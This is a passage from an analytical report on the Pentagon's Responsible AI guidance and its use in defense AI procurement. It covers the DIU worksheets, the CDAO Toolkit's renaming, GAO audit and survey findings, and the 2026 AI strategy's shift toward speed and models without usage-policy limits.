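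The Toolkit's strongest link to a binding rule is to Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapon systems, an area critics had accused DIU of ignoring. The directive requires projects to show that they have plans to stay consistent with the AI Ethical Principles and the Pathway. Completed Toolkit records can serve as evidence of this, although other documents could presumably also meet the requirement. CDAO adds that the same records would be useful in legal reviews and in the review that grants an "authority to operate", the approval a system needs before it runs on the department's networks.

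Johnson and Hanna hoped to put the same requirement into other policies and described Directive 3000.09 as a "pathfinder" for doing so. They also planned mock reviews and a special version of the Toolkit for the directive's reviews before development and before fielding. By August 2024, Brooks wrote more generally of versions to support "approvals and reviews for various use cases". Both presentations also listed using the Toolkit to track how Responsible AI affects mission success as a priority. This would have helped show whether the approach works, but neither presentation reported any results.

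### Generative AI and a new name

In December 2024 CDAO released a version of the toolkit for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), it kept the structure and much of the content of the original, with new or modified questions and 33 additional tools. It starts with a prescreening guide that helps users decide whether generative AI suits their need at all, which is close to DIU's old opening question about the task. The guide has a different purpose from the triage tool that DIU requested, though the two sound similar.

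The presentation of the Toolkit was changing as well. In the 2024 slides, a "Gate" filter showed the most essential questions, and users could sort questions by ethical principle. In Johnson's 2025 slides, the essential questions are called the "Rapid Deployment Toolkit", and ethical principles no longer appear among the listed filters. The old name implied that the questions could stop a project, so the new one suggests a different attitude to them.

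Between February and August 2026, CDAO renamed the whole product from the *Responsible AI (RAI) Toolkit* to the *AI Assurance (AIA) Toolkit*. The February text promises alignment with "responsible AI best practices" and help with "potential risks and ethical considerations". The August text changes "responsible AI" to "AI assurance" and omits the ethical considerations. CDAO also dropped its description of the Toolkit as a "Minimum Viable Product" (a first version with just enough features to be usable), which it had kept for more than two years.

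CDAO had used the word "assurance" before. In early 2024, Johnson and Hanna used it to promote Responsible AI to commanders, industry and allies. The word has the advantage of sounding like engineering, but it is narrower than "responsible", because a team can be assured that a system does what its buyers want without having asked whether they should want it. The edits to the web page don't establish that CDAO changed the underlying questions, and they left some of the older language in place. In both versions, CDAO describes a self-evaluation and promises alignment with the AI Ethical Principles, and the disclaimer on the renamed page still includes the phrase "responsible adoption of AI".

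## Whether later defense buying followed the guidance

No public solicitation, statement of work or contract since 2023 appears to require the Defense Innovation Unit's (DIU's) worksheets or the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, and there is no public count of the Toolkit's users. Most of the evidence on later buying comes from auditors, mainly at Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). They found that the Defense Department was years late with its guidance on buying AI and had very few people working on Responsible AI. In a small survey, officials on four of ten projects said their requirements did not match the department's Responsible AI tenets. The survey did not measure whether anyone used the worksheets.

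### Traces in purchasing documents

In 2022 DIU still expected everyone on a project to work through the worksheets, but no public evidence shows whether it does now.

DIU is still interested in testing. In March 2026, it and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US spy agencies, asked companies for an "evaluation harness", a tool for testing vendors' AI. The program is called MYSTIC DEPOT (DefenseScoop, 2026). In the 2022 trial, DIU had relied on vendors to describe their own metrics, so such a tool could fill a gap. But the government could run these tests without anyone filling in a worksheet.

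CDAO's own purchases are better evidence, because CDAO wrote the Toolkit. Its *Frontier AI Strategic Focus Area*, a 2025 call for the most advanced commercial models and related products, describes plans to award about $50 million in that fiscal year. Companies applied with a five-minute video. CDAO said it might prefer products that already ran on government networks, but it did not mention the AI Ethical Principles, the worksheets or the Toolkit. It did list monitoring tools and risk assessment frameworks among the products it wanted to buy. CDAO judged the videos under a separate announcement, which may contain further criteria.

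The second example is an agreement for preparing data for AI, worth up to $241.6 million over five years. CDAO's *Data Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Development (DRAID) Services Basic Ordering Agreement (BOA)* (2025) is the guide for officials placing orders. For its own orders, CDAO lists 12 documents, including a cost estimate, a market research report and a plan for checking the vendor's work, but none specifically about Responsible AI. The suggested criteria for comparing bids include staffing and knowledge of the customer's organization, but not the bidder's Responsible AI strategy, which DIU had recommended in 2022. Buyers can add their own criteria.

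The Department of Energy (2026) has pointed its buyers to the Pathway more directly. Its May 2026 letter on buying unbiased AI exempted AI that forms part of a national security system and, in a footnote, referred agencies to existing guidelines for those systems, including the Pathway. So the Pathway still has some standing outside the Pentagon, though a recommendation in a footnote is much weaker than a contract requirement to complete a worksheet.

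The lack of public examples is weak evidence about DIU, which negotiates each agreement separately and rarely has reason to publish a statement of work. Most federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses, but the Defense Department is exempt. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) had to draw its defense cases from a classified list of more than 200 activities. A program office could require the worksheets in every agreement without outsiders knowing.

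However, a requirement can influence who wins a contract only if companies see it before they bid. Two of CDAO's 2025 buying documents don't mention such a requirement, which is modest evidence that DIU's advice had not become routine even in the office that published the Toolkit.

### The missing rules for buying AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023) compared how 13 private companies said they bought AI with the Pentagon's documents. It found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI and no concrete plans or timeline for writing it, though parts of the department had their own informal resources.

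GAO recommended that CDAO and the department's acquisition offices write the guidance, and that the Army, Navy and Air Force then each produce a version. The department agreed with all four recommendations and planned to publish an instruction by September 2024. In April 2026 GAO still listed all four as open. Its progress notes dated from about late 2023, so they may not cover later work. The three services can't do much on their recommendations until the department completes the first.

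CDAO's promised contract language was also late. In June 2022, the Pathway assigned CDAO an acquisition toolkit that would include standard wording for solicitations, criteria for evaluating AI systems, and contract clauses on testing and monitoring. According to GAO, the toolkit was still under development in September 2025.

The DoD Inspector General (2024) set out to evaluate how well CDAO governs and buys AI, but reported that CDAO's policy work was so incomplete that the evaluators concentrated on that instead of the purchases. They made no finding about what CDAO bought and said only that they would consider a later evaluation.

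The policy findings still help explain the delays. The deputy secretary had asked for a directive defining CDAO's role by June 1, 2022, but it was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed the coordination it required and a shortage of staff to publish policy. They also told the DoD Inspector General that the lack of policy had caused confusion about CDAO's responsibilities. Without the directive, CDAO would have found it hard to tell the military services what to put in their contracts. The department has since issued the directive, which GAO cited in October 2026.

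### Four purchases up close

In April 2026 GAO reported on 13 federal AI acquisitions, for which it had examined 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. Four of the acquisitions were military:

- Maven, run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, picks out potential targets in imagery for people to assess.
- NIPRGPT is an Air Force chatbot for staff across the department.
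- Cyclops helps with targeting on the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle.
- Project Linchpin supplies the Army with AI infrastructure and testing.

Maven is the most useful case because its managers learned from experience why DIU's first planning question matters. The department funded the program without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities quickly. Officials then found they could not hold vendors accountable for their weekly deliverables. They have since been adding performance metrics to follow-on contracts, and they tested several companies' products under small contracts before committing to larger ones. GAO does not credit the worksheets or the Toolkit with these practices. Maven's first contracts also predate the Guidelines, so their weaknesses don't show that the Guidelines failed.

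The Army rejected a proposal for the XM-30 with license fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. Officials at Project Linchpin told GAO that buyers often count the cost of training a model but forget the infrastructure needed to keep it running. Some of DIU's partners had come to the same conclusion earlier from the worksheets' questions about upkeep.

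The department did not systematically collect lessons like these, because its policies did not require it to. Officials at all the agencies GAO selected said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own, and that contract terms already vetted by an agency would help. This is discouraging, because DIU had published its questions several years earlier and CDAO had released the Toolkit more than a year earlier. The defense officials may have seen one or both, but if so, what they saw had not met their need. The department agreed to change its policies so that officials collect lessons and share them with other agencies.

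The largest agreements GAO mentions came after the period it studied in depth. In July 2025 the department signed other transaction agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. The combined ceiling of $800 million is about seven times the value of all 41 AI awards DIU had made by September 2022, though the department may spend much less. Contracting officials were as free as DIU to include the worksheets in such agreements or leave them out.

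### What ten projects reported

The broadest evidence is in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report to Congress of October 14, 2026. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

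| Subject | Answers from the ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Requirements in line with the Responsible AI tenets | Four said theirs were not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Oversight bodies set out in guidance | Nine had them or had begun to set them up |
| Oversight activities set out in guidance | Seven had taken steps |

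The answers on requirements matter most for buying because a vendor builds to the requirements and has no contractual reason to do extra work on safety or traceability. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, cautioned that some of the projects were at an early stage (NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Their managers may add requirements later, though this is harder once a company has set its price.

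The six teams that had identified risks may be better prepared than the four that hadn't, because those four may have harmless tools or may not have looked for risks. The seven positive answers on monitoring refer only to plans, and DIU's 2022 trial had found that customers rarely budget for monitoring.

Some written responses describe practical obstacles. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, according to Bot Mutiny. The Air Force said that it had too little insight into the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. DIU responded to a similar problem in 2022 by asking for less information, which suits a prototype better than a model that a service will depend on for years.

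The results can't be generalized to the department, as GAO warned. CDAO officials knew of 378 AI projects in February 2026 and thought the real number was probably higher, so the survey covered less than 3 percent of them. Even if GAO had drawn its ten projects at random, four negative answers would be compatible with anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent of all the department's AI projects giving that answer.

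GAO also asked about the tenets, which are much broader than DIU's questions. A team could complete all three worksheets and still have formal requirements that did not match the tenets, or write excellent requirements without having heard of DIU. The survey therefore helps show how far the department's general approach had spread, but it provides very little evidence about the worksheets.

Czyz told NPR that teams had this much freedom because the tenets come from a memo, which is "not a department instruction", although the department had signaled that its staff should put the tenets into practice.

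### Few staff and an idle council

The Pentagon was short of people to spread the approach. A 2023 memo authorized ten Responsible AI positions at CDAO, including an AI ethicist. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office had filled only three by February 2026. That is one person for every 126 known projects. Officials in GAO's survey asked for more access to people who understand the guidelines, which DIU's projects had in the 2022 trial.

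The Responsible AI Working Council might have made up for some of this by letting offices share what they knew and discuss how to use the guidance, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including the generative AI version of the Toolkit. Officials from four department components told GAO that during the gap they had problems that collaboration would have eased. Bot Mutiny reports that the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its tasks under the Pathway and that the Air Force struggled to learn from others while it built its own governance structure. The council has resumed its meetings but still has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets.

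In August 2025, the department also moved CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering. CDAO had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary, whose office had issued both the tenets and the Pathway. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant positions while the restructuring continued.

By April 2026, nearly four years after the Pathway came out, CDAO's records listed 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort as unfinished. The other 35 make up 55 percent of the total, but that is only a rough measure of progress because the tasks vary so much in size and importance. Naming a Responsible AI lead in each component was one of the first tasks the department completed. When GAO last checked, the department still lacked the acquisition toolkit, which would have mattered more to vendors than these appointments.

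GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the staffing problem. The department agreed to both in an email but set no date. A GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by October 22, though that was only eight days after publication. The department's record on earlier advice is a stronger reason for doubt. In a previous review, GAO had asked for a timeline for defining and identifying the AI workforce. The department partially agreed and planned to assign job codes by September 2026, but said it needed more money. As of September 2025, it had sent GAO no further information. In October 2026, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's older recommendations on the AI workforce and on collaboration.

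### A new meaning for "responsible"

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, a name the Defense Department has also used since September 2025. He wanted an "AI-first" force, with new deadlines for development and metrics for how new AI capabilities affect the mission. The metrics fit well with DIU's demand for a measure and a benchmark.

Two other provisions changed what a buyer should look for. In GAO's summary, Responsible AI now means using models "free from usage policy constraints" that could limit lawful military applications. A usage policy is an AI company's rules on what customers may not do with its model. Hegseth also made model objectivity a primary procurement criterion.

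Suppose one company offers a target-recognition model, answers all of DIU's questions well, and forbids customers to use the model in weapons that fire without human approval. A second company sets no limits on use but has never tested its model in fog. If the law permits weapons of that kind, the first company's ban is a problem under the strategy, though none of DIU's worksheet questions would have raised it. The second company meets the new condition but still has to pass any tests the buyer requires.

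There is a reasonable argument for the condition. Elected officials and military commanders answer for how the armed forces use a weapon, and a supplier that can forbid lawful uses takes part of that decision away from them. But a usage limit can also mean that the company doesn't think its model is reliable enough for a task. A buyer who treats every limit as an obstacle may overlook the limits of the model's testing, which matter under the department's own principle of reliability.

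"Objectivity" probably comes from a wider federal campaign. In July 2025 the president signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and in December the White House budget office issued guidance on "unbiased AI principles". The idea overlaps with the department's equitable principle, but the two differ in practice. For example, a company's chatbot could be neutral on politics while its X-ray model misses every case of a rare disease.

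Hegseth also told CDAO to bring existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy, according to EconoTimes. CDAO removed "Responsible AI" from the Toolkit's name sometime in the following months. The strategy may have been the reason, but the timing alone doesn't establish that. GAO's survey can't show the strategy's effect, because the ten respondents answered months before Hegseth issued it.

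### Speed and its critics

In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, Hegseth complained of staffing and committee cycles that last months or years, and said that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". GAO agrees that US adversaries are investing heavily in military AI. There is also good evidence that federal buying is slow. Officials at all five agencies in GAO's April review said that traditional purchasing is poorly suited to the pace of AI, and leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that some contracts take two years to award.

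AI researchers and international organizations have long called for strict regulation of AI in weapons that could become unpredictable or operate with little human control. According to NPR, they argue that such weapons could endanger soldiers and civilians and cause wars to escalate quickly.

Hegseth's argument depends on how much time the checks take. DIU estimated that its worksheets took hours, in a buying process that took months. The council can't have slowed buying much either, since it went for months without meeting and officials in four components said they had needed it. His complaint is stronger against the Toolkit, which is much longer.

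Failures in weapons can be catastrophic, as the critics say, but that doesn't mean questionnaires prevent them. The Pathway rests on the hope that Responsible AI will speed adoption by giving people good reason to trust the systems. The department has not published the comparison needed to test this, which would record how long similar projects took with and without the reviews and how often their systems failed in use.
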